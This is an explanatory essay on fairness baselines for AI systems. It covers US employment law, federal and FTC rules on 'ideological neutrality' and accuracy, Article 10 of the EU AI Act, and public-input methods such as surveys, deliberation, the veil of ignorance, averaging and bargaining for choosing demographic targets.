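In their 1978 *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for identifying adverse impact. They compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, and generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a company, which hires 50 of the men and 38 of the women. The women's rate is 76% of the men's, so the agencies would generally expect the company to justify how it hires. If it had hired 40 women, the ratio would have been exactly 80%, which meets the threshold.

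This is a loose version of demographic parity, with the applicants as the reference distribution. It flags a possible problem but does not define fairness, since an employer who fails it can still defend the practice as job-related.

The four-fifths rule is a crude screen. If a company hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 60%, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 80%. The Guidelines allow for this by telling agencies to be careful with small numbers. The ratio also depends on which outcome one counts. A company that keeps 99% of its men and 90% of its women after a trial period passes easily, with a ratio of 91%, although it dismisses women at ten times the rate of men.

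### The ban on adjusting scores

An employer whose test produces unequal rates might want to correct the scores, as many state employment offices did with a general aptitude test in the 1980s. They reported each applicant's rank within their racial group, so a Black applicant could receive a much higher rank than a white applicant with the same raw score.

Congress banned the practice in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, use different pass marks or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If Maya's test had been for a job, the employer could not have treated her 60 as a 70 because of her group. It also could not have set a separate pass mark for each group, the policy that did best in the simulated college.

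Disparate-impact law gives employers a reason to look at the rates for each group, but the 1991 ban prevents them from using group membership to even out the scores. They can change the test for everybody, for example by dropping a section that has little to do with the job, but there are limits on doing this once people have taken the test. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

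Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April of that year the president ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints against employers, moved to close its pending disparate-impact charges in September, and in December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. But Congress also wrote disparate impact into Title VII in the 1991 Act, and a president can't repeal a statute, so workers can still sue. An employer using AI to screen applicants still has a legal reason to check its selection rates, even if federal agencies are unlikely to ask about them.

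### Neutral AI as a condition of sale

In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Trump, 2025), that sets standards for the language models the federal government buys. The order treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a threat to accurate output. Its objections include the manipulation of how races and sexes appear in model output. This assumes there is an unmanipulated way for them to appear, which the order doesn't identify.

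Russell Vought, the director of the White House budget office, told agencies how to apply the order in memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It has two principles:

- Truth-seeking means that a model answers factual questions truthfully, gives priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admits uncertainty where reliable information is missing or contradictory.
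- Ideological neutrality means that a model is a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers to favour a dogma. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The baseline for the first principle is the facts. The baseline for the second is roughly what the model would write if nobody had deliberately slanted it. A model that leans left only because of its training text might satisfy the part about developers' intentions but still not be a "nonpartisan" tool. The memorandum doesn't explain how to determine what counts as nonpartisan.

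Agencies judge compliance mostly from paperwork. A vendor must supply at least its acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model, guidance for users, and a way for users to complain about outputs. An agency can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, and for details of any changes made to comply with the rules of another government, including a state such as Colorado. The memorandum doesn't set a passing score on any test. A vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose its contract. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

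The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. The March draft named DEI as a forbidden dogma and, according to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, let the government test models against benchmarks it would not disclose. The firm warned that a company's ordinary checks for demographic bias might count as ideological content. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* describes a June draft that no longer mentioned DEI but required contractors to "ensure" compliance, where the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts.

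The final clause, mandatory for new contracts since October 19, 2026, is much milder. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause drops the list of principles and asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The government can still ask for documents tied to the principles, and it keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she doesn't know exactly what that phrase means and that people would read it very differently.

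The Pentagon issued its own guidance a day after the clause became mandatory. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes three templates that officials can adapt to the risk of each purchase. Officials can use one to decide which documents to require, another to tell vendors what to submit, and a third for the contract wording. The baseline is the same as in the order, and compliance again depends on what the vendor submits.

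Compared with *Hazelwood*, these rules are precise about procedure but vague about the comparison. The Court had a method for deciding when a gap was too large, and it told the trial judge what evidence would help to choose between the comparison figures of 5.7% and 15.4%. A contracting officer who receives a vendor's bias scores has no guidance on either point. This may be tolerable for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, where few answers are political, but it is a bigger problem for a chatbot that answers the public's questions about immigration.

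### The FTC and the "suppression of accuracy"

The 2025 order applied only to what the government buys. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's statement that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" how models work in the private market. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers from deceptive business practices, proposed a policy that would apply to that market.

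The FTC (2026) announced the draft on July 1, after a 2–0 vote, and took comments until the end of the month. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out the argument, which runs as follows:

1. AI companies sell their systems as tools for solving problems and suggest that the output is the best they can reasonably achieve.
2. Consumers therefore expect accuracy, unless the company tells them otherwise.
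3. A company that deliberately steers outputs towards some other goal, without saying so, deceives them. The draft's example is a model trained to correct "historical injustices" when it answers a factual question.
4. The company's motive makes no difference, even if it was obeying a state law.
5. A state law that requires such steering gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC's draft policy statement generally excuses hallucinations, which are unintentional false statements caused by a model's technical limits. It also excuses companies that give clear and prominent notice, but a notice buried in the terms of service isn't enough.

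At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal. Even a final version would be guidance on how the agency interprets existing law, and the courts could interpret that law differently.

### Colorado

The draft's main example of a state law is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which Colorado had rewritten weeks earlier. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the state had already repealed the rules at the centre of the dispute. The FTC's summary, reposted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), calls the Act "recently revised", and Inside Privacy cites it as a bill enacted on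 May 14, 2026. The revised law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law*.

The FTC objects that Colorado can hold an AI company liable when its customers' use of a system leads to discriminatory results. To protect itself, the company might make the system's predictions less accurate. Accuracy can fall because approving two groups of loan applicants at the same rate usually leads to more mistakes when the groups repay at different rates.

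But narrowing a disparity doesn't always reduce accuracy. National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the FTC of falsely claiming that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. Suppose a lender can choose between two programs that are each right about 85% of applicants. With the first, women's approval rate is 70% of men's, and with the second it is 90%. Choosing the second doesn't mislead anyone about accuracy. And if the records are skewed, as arrest records can be, correcting for the skew can make forecasts of what people actually do more accurate. The conflict between the FTC and Colorado is therefore narrower than the draft suggests. It arises when a company has already found the most accurate system it can and the law still pushes it to change the results.

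### Comments on the draft

FDD, a foreign-policy think tank in Washington, was among the draft's supporters. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (FDD, 2026), it called the draft "an important step" and asked the agency to go further by having companies tell users when an answer relies heavily on state media from countries such as China or Russia. An advantage of this disclosure is that nobody has to rule on whether the answer is true.

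FDD also reports that state-aligned media are "overrepresented" in American models' answers about international conflicts, a claim that again needs a reference distribution. FDD attributes this to the outlets publishing a great deal and not charging readers. If so, the models may closely reflect what is freely available online, and the complaint is that they should follow a different distribution, such as the mix of sources a careful researcher would use.

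Many of the objections were about free speech. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) argue in *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* that the FTC has never policed encyclopedias or news for objectivity. In 2004 its chairman declined to investigate Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced", because he couldn't have judged the slogan without judging the news. They also cite a footnote where the FTC admits that the exact line for bias "may be difficult to draw", though it is confident that forcing a system to put one ideological goal above everything else crosses that line.

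Sayyed (2026) makes a more technical objection. Under the FTC's established policy on deception, when a company's implied promise isn't obvious from its words, the agency needs outside evidence of what consumers took it to mean. The draft assumes that consumers expect accuracy above all. That is plausible for a tax calculator, but the agency would have to ask consumers what they expect from a picture of a chief executive.

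The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organisations signed, urged the FTC to withdraw the draft. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, did the same in *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). They warned that a later administration could use the same power against models whose answers on climate or vaccines it disliked.

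### Accuracy without a correct answer

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also argue that accuracy has a clear meaning for software that diagnoses a disease, a less clear one for software that rates job applicants, and no coherent one for a language model as a whole. In the strictest technical sense, an accurate language model matches the probabilities of the text it learned from, and by that standard it should repeat a popular error as often as that text does. The groups add that there is no unaltered model to go back to, because turning a text predictor into a usable chatbot takes choices at every stage. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, likewise says the FTC misunderstands how developers build these systems.

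"Incoherent" is a bit too strong. If a model answers a thousand factual questions, the share it gets right is a reasonable measure of its accuracy on them. If a developer secretly trained it to give false figures for the share of chief executives who are women, users would have good reason to feel deceived, whatever the developer's politics.

A request to invent a chief executive is different, because no output is false. The FTC's theory would apply differently to three hypothetical developers. The first has a model that unintentionally makes 90% of its American chief executives women. The second adjusts its model to give 33%, to match the workforce, and the third adjusts its model to give 50%. The theory would barely apply to the first developer, which hasn't steered anything on purpose, even though its output is the furthest from the workforce. The second has steered its output towards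 the actual workforce share. Only the third seems to be at risk, and only if users expected something else. Requiring a notice only from the third developer would be a form of status quo neutrality.

The FTC could reply that its draft is mainly about factual questions and that a notice is easy to write. The developer could state under the picture that its generator shows women and men equally often in every job. That would address any deception without settling which share is right. Asking all three developers for such a notice would be fairer, since a user can't guess any of their targets from a single picture. Critics such as Szóka and colleagues would still object on free-speech grounds, because they regard the notices the FTC has in mind as speech compelled by the government.

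### Representative data in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates a system's data much more than its outputs. Article 10 covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit scoring and school admissions. Developers must train and test these systems on data that is relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Where applicable, the data must also have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system is meant to be used, and take account of the place and setting of that use.

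The reference distribution here is therefore the population the system serves. A company that trains hiring software on Swedish applicants and sells it in Portugal would have to show that the data suits Portuguese applicants. The Act doesn't give a number for "sufficiently", and matching the population may not be enough. If a group is 1% of applicants, a proportional sample of 1,000 contains ten of its members, too few to measure how often the software misjudges them, so a developer who takes the requirement's purpose seriously would collect more data on that group.

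Representative data can also accurately reflect past unfairness, such as a company's years of rejecting qualified women. Article 10 separately requires developers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take steps to prevent or reduce them. The Act doesn't say what the corrected data should look like, so a developer still has to decide whether it should show equal hiring rates or the rates that fair managers would have produced.

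To find such biases, developers often need to know people's ethnicity or religion, but European privacy law tightly restricts the use of this information. The Act lets developers use it to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems if other data, such as artificial records, isn't enough. They must delete it afterwards. American employers can usually collect such information, but the 1991 ban limits how they can use it to adjust test scores.

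The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. It also proposed extending permission to use sensitive data for bias checks to developers of other AI systems.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply to an image generator that people use to illustrate a slide or a story. The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but it doesn't specify whom the models should depict when someone asks for a picture of a doctor.

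## Surveys, deliberation and compromise as ways to settle disagreement

When the law doesn't specify whom a picture of a doctor should show, a developer could ask the people who will look at it.

*Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) surveyed 719 Americans who were representative of the country by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants first estimated how many out of ten CEOs, firefighters, nurses, kindergartners, thieves and terrorists were men or women. (They evidently took "kindergartners" to mean teachers, since they thought 79% were women.) Nine unrelated questions, such as how many people suffer from depression, helped to hide the study's purpose. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated images of ten people from one of the six categories, with the number of women ranging from zero to ten, and judged which mix was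 appropriate.

Participants' choices followed their beliefs about the actual mix. On average, they thought 20% of CEOs were women and chose about 34%. They thought 24% of nurses were men and chose roughly 35%. The choices for terrorists also moved significantly towards parity, so a wish to open careers to women can't be the whole explanation. For the other three categories, the average choice didn't differ significantly from the average belief.

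| What participants chose | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Exactly the mix they believed to be real | 26% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 5% |
| Mostly the gender they believed to be the minority | 12% |
| Only the gender they believed to be the majority, although they thought the category was mixed | 14% |

Most of the other answers kept the same gender in the majority but changed its share. Many were off by only 10 percentage points, the smallest possible difference, and some participants may have forgotten their earlier estimates. Richter and colleagues therefore treat 26% as the minimum share who wanted pictures to match reality. Men and women answered similarly, as did people with low and high scores on a sexism scale.

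The conclusion in the paper's title fits firefighters better than CEOs. For CEOs, only 18% of participants chose exactly the gender mix they believed to exist, while 64% chose fewer men than they believed there were. Most of them still wanted a male majority. Few people wanted exact parity, but many seem to have wanted a mix between parity and what they believed the workforce to be.

A developer who accepts these results still has to decide whether to match users' beliefs or the facts. The participants estimated that 20% of chief executives are women. The actual figure is 11% in the Fortune 500 and 33% among all American chief executives, so it isn't clear that they were wrong.

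The study covered only gender and only Americans. It showed ten people at once, whereas someone who asks for "a CEO" often gets only one. Participants could also have understood "appropriate" differently, some as accurate and others as fair. Richter and colleagues say that users' preferences can't determine what is ethically right, and that designers may depart from them if they state their reasons openly. This seems right, since people surveyed in 1950 might have preferred pictures in which every doctor was a man. Richter and colleagues also suggest that people might answer differently after thinking about the principles behind each option.

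### Writing rules with the public

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They built on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a written list of principles. The process had five steps:

1. Participants voted on short statements, starting with 21 that the researchers had supplied. After 30 votes they could add their own.
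2. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and proposals that training couldn't carry out, which left 275 statements.
3. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement.
4. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution.
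5. They trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used.

The multiplication favours statements that both groups support. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement with 86% support in each group scores 0.74, which is above the cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 99% support in the larger group and 60% in the smaller one scores 0.59 and fails, although its overall support is also 86%.

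*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring helps a minority only if the software identifies it as a group. If 5% of each group opposed a statement, it would score 0.90 and easily pass, even if all the opponents were disabled people with the same complaint.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well at maths and language.

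However, its answers to opinion polls were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which is a good reason not to assume that a population wants a chatbot to share its opinions.

People can also agree on a rule and disagree about what it requires. One of the public's principles favours the response that is "as unbiased and objective as possible". Someone who wants 33% of fictional chief executives to be women and someone who wants 50% could both vote for that principle, because each thinks the other's target is biased. The researchers also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict.

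OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a later exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four possible answers to each prompt, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a model applying the Model Spec, the company's rules for how its models should behave. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Internal reviewers decided which changes to adopt, and OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI accepts that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests that future work could define several defaults.

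*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the public and a committee repeatedly revise the rules for national AI models. It reports that the rules stayed stable in a test where half the citizens were malevolent, provided that well-intentioned people held 75% of the committee's seats. A country would still need a trustworthy way to fill those seats.

### Deliberation with an AI mediator

Voting on short statements gives people little chance to answer one another. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents an AI mediator meant to give them that chance, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group, usually five people, writes an opinion in private. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. A simulated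 election based on those predictions selects the leading drafts, which the members then rank. They criticise the winner, and the system writes revised versions.

In experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators had some training and a financial incentive but weren't professionals.

The researchers also measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so an 80–20 split scores 60 points. After mediation, the gap grew by about 8 points on average, the same change as moving from 80–20 to 84–16. It didn't grow when people only read and rated one another's opinions.

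The mediator's first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, equal to the minority's average share of the group. After group members criticized the statements, the weight rose to 36%. Deliberation therefore moved the statements away from proportional weighting, and participants preferred the revised versions.

Tessler and colleagues then held an online assembly of 200 people demographically representative of the United Kingdom. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, but opinions on Brexit didn't change. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the mediator doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief could end up agreeing on it.

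Agreement may also be the wrong thing to maximise. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A mediator rewarded for approval could write something vague that leaves out the point in dispute. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) allows for a statement of what the group agrees on and what it doesn't, which would be more useful. A group discussing what share of fictional chief executives should be women might agree that 90% is too high and record that it is split between 33% and 50%.

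Adding an AI facilitator doesn't always improve a discussion. In a charity-allocation experiment reported in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), average satisfaction was 4.5 with no facilitator and with each of two kinds of AI facilitation. Participants felt about equally heard in all three cases.

Some researchers would let AI agents deliberate in people's place. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that the time people have for reading and replying is now what limits deliberation. But the agents may agree too easily, as *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found. This would matter more in a dispute about values, where the developer needs to know how many people remain unconvinced.

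### Choosing without knowing your own position

People in a deliberation usually know which rule would benefit them. John Rawls proposed that people choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in five studies with 2,508 people.

Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money, on fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were really computer programs. Each participant chose a principle for an AI assistant, which would either help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible by helping people who already had dense fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others didn't.

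In four of the five studies, participants who didn't know their field chose to help the worst-off more often than those who knew it. In the second study, one of the largest, their odds of making that choice were 2.6 times as high. At that ratio, if half of the informed participants made that choice, about 72% of the uninformed ones would.

The researchers then gave people a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some of those who had chosen to help the worst-off would now lose by it. Among them, 66% of the people who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. The veil's effect therefore seems to last after people learn their own interests. Participants' references to fairness also predicted their choices much better than their attitudes to risk did.

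However, the effect depended on the wording. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the fifth study, when the researchers showed the same charts but called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B".

The outcome may also depend on which options people are given. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer in which 34 groups of five students considered four principles for distributing income. One was to raise the average as far as possible while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Weidinger and colleagues note that this earlier research found support for such mixed principles, which participants in their own study couldn't choose. The closest equivalent for generated pictures is a minimum share for each group.

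Applying the result to generated pictures is difficult because it isn't obvious who is worst off. In the tree game, it is the person with the sparsest field. In pictures, it could be the smallest group, the group that appears least often relative to its size, or a group that appears often but only as criminals. Weidinger and colleagues say that this kind of evidence can inform a debate about values but can't settle it.

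### Who gets a vote

In each of these exercises, the organisers first chose who would take part. Huang and colleagues recruited American adults and acknowledge that other publics might have written different rules. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, which has roughly 4% of the world's people. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* brought together 503 people from India and the United States. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which consulted the public on Colorado's AI law in 2025, recruited 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado.

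A vote can't show who should take part in a decision, because someone must first decide who may vote on that question. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Suppose a city has two residents for every commuter, and 60% of residents think only residents should vote on its traffic rules, while the other residents and all the commuters disagree. If only residents vote on whether to include commuters, they exclude them by 60% to 40%. If commuters vote on it too, they are included by 60% to 40%, so in both cases the result supports whichever electorate was chosen at the start.

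One answer is that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. For a chatbot used worldwide, this would include people who never use it, such as a job applicant whose letter an employer asks it to summarise, and might include nearly everyone. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected depends on which option wins, and even on which options are considered, so we can't identify these people before the decision. He concluded that the principle would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything.

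In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign wants community decisions to be "informed by" everyone they affect, which is easier to achieve than giving everyone a vote.

Another answer limits the vote to people who are subject to the rule, as residents are subject to a country's laws. This gives a smaller group but fits AI models awkwardly, because a company's default doesn't bind anyone the way a law does. Someone who dislikes a picture generator can use another one, but someone whose government uses a chatbot to decide benefit claims can't, and so has a much stronger case for a vote on how it behaves.

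The third answer is to let each country set the defaults for people within its borders. States already have electorates, courts and ways to change a decision, and a worldwide company can usually tell which country a user is in. But borders are partly the result of past wars, and some governments don't let their citizens vote freely. A national default also affects people elsewhere. For example, Swedish voters would decide how Nigerians appear in stories written for Swedish users.

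States seem the most workable electorates for questions that national law already covers, such as hiring. The case for using them is weaker when the question is how to portray foreigners, because the people portrayed have at least as good a claim to be heard. A developer can also count the votes in several plausible electorates, and if the same option wins in all of them, it doesn't need to choose between them.

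### Averaging the targets

Even a person deciding alone can be unsure which target is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty when the doubt is about values rather than facts. Suppose a developer gives a weight of 50% to matching current chief executives (33% women), 30% to matching residents (49.8%) and 20% to a temporary remedy of 67%. The weighted average is

$$0.5 \times 33 + 0.3 \times 49.8 + 0.2 \times 67 = 44.8$$

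The developer would therefore aim for about 45% women, which matches none of the three targets. This compromise is sensible if coming close to a target is nearly as good as matching it. It makes less sense for an economist's simulation, where 45% would misrepresent the workforce.

The average is the best choice if harm grows with the square of the distance from the correct target. If harm grows in direct proportion to the distance, every figure from 33% to 49.8% does equally well with these weights.

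Averaging also assumes that a miss of 10 points is equally serious whichever target is correct. If a miss were three times as serious under the remedial view, the best figure would rise from 45% to 51%. Supporters of a target therefore have a reason to exaggerate how serious it would be to miss it. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns of this problem in systems that add up the strength of people's preferences. Averaging also leaves out anyone who thinks there should be no target, because they have no number to contribute.

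Picking one of the three targets at random for each request, with the same weights, would also produce about 45% women overall. A user who asks for a single picture couldn't tell which method was used. Like the proportional rules for combining preferences, the random method gives each side its share of the decisions instead of blending the targets.

### Bargaining

Another approach is to imagine a negotiation between a supporter of each target. In a method devised by the mathematician John Nash, each side's gain is how much better a deal is for them than no deal. The best deal makes the product of the gains as large as possible, with each gain raised to the power of that side's weight:

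$$(\text{gain}_1)^{0.5} \times (\text{gain}_2)^{0.3} \times (\text{gain}_3)^{0.2}$$

Suppose each supporter cares only about how many points the output is from their target, and the model stays as it is if they can't agree.

| Method | Women among fictional chief executives |
|---|---|
| Use the target with the largest weight | 33% |
| Weighted average | 45% |
| Bargaining, if the model now gives 10% women | 33% |
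| Bargaining, if the model now gives 90% women | 53% |

One clear advantage of bargaining over averaging is that a side can't get a better deal by exaggerating how much every miss matters. If it says that every miss matters three times as much, its gain from every possible deal triples, so the best deal stays the same.

But the result depends heavily on the starting point. When the model gives 90% women, the supporter of 67% has the least to lose if the talks fail, so they can hold out for a higher figure. The other two could reasonably object that an accident of training shouldn't strengthen anyone's position. This is the problem of status quo neutrality again, and fixing it requires a fairer starting point, which the three may also disagree about.

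### Different targets for different uses

Negotiators can often do better by settling several questions at once. Suppose the model has three equally common uses: workforce simulations, stories set in the present, and career guides for schoolchildren. The three supporters could agree on 33% for simulations, 49.8% for stories and 67% for career guides. The table assumes that each supporter gives 80% of their concern to one use and 10% to each of the other two.

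| Supporter of | Average miss with 45% everywhere | Average miss with separate targets |
|---|---|---|
| Current chief executives, mainly for simulations | 12 points | 5.1 points |
| Residents, mainly for stories | 4.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Temporary remedy, mainly for career guides | 22 points | 5.1 points |

All three do better with separate targets because they care about different things. If each cared equally about all three uses, the first two would prefer 45% everywhere, with average misses of 12 and 4.8 points instead of 16.9 and 11.3 with separate targets.

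This also fits the view of Zheng and colleagues that a target needs a declared use. They add that relying on several reference populations for the same use also requires a rule for combining them. Separate targets reduce the need for that rule but don't remove it, because many people type "a CEO" without stating a purpose.

### Facts, purposes and values

Whether these methods help depends on what people disagree about:

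| Method | Disagreement about facts | Disagreement about purpose | Disagreement about values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Shows what people believe, but not whether it is true | Can show what users want from a vague request | Counts supporters of each view |
| Deliberation | Can correct errors if participants get reliable evidence | Can reveal that people had different uses in mind | Changes some minds and shows where the rest still differ |
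| Veil of ignorance | Doesn't help | Doesn't help | Reduces self-interest, but not sincere disagreement |
| Averaging | Useful for uncertain estimates | Can produce a figure that suits no use | Gives a decision without agreement |
| Bargaining | Doesn't help | Can give each use its own target | Gives a decision that each side prefers to no deal |

Factual disagreements are usually the easiest to settle. Someone who thinks 20% of all American chief executives are women can look up the official figure, and may then change their mind about which pictures they want. Disagreements about purpose can also disappear once people notice that, for example, one of them has a simulation in mind and the other a children's book.

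Two people may know the official figure, both have the plain prompt "a CEO" in mind, and still disagree about whether pictures should follow the figure. Discussion may not resolve the disagreement, but they could accept the result of a vote if both consider the electorate and the procedure fair. The developer would then have a target to use, and the person who lost could still argue that it is wrong.
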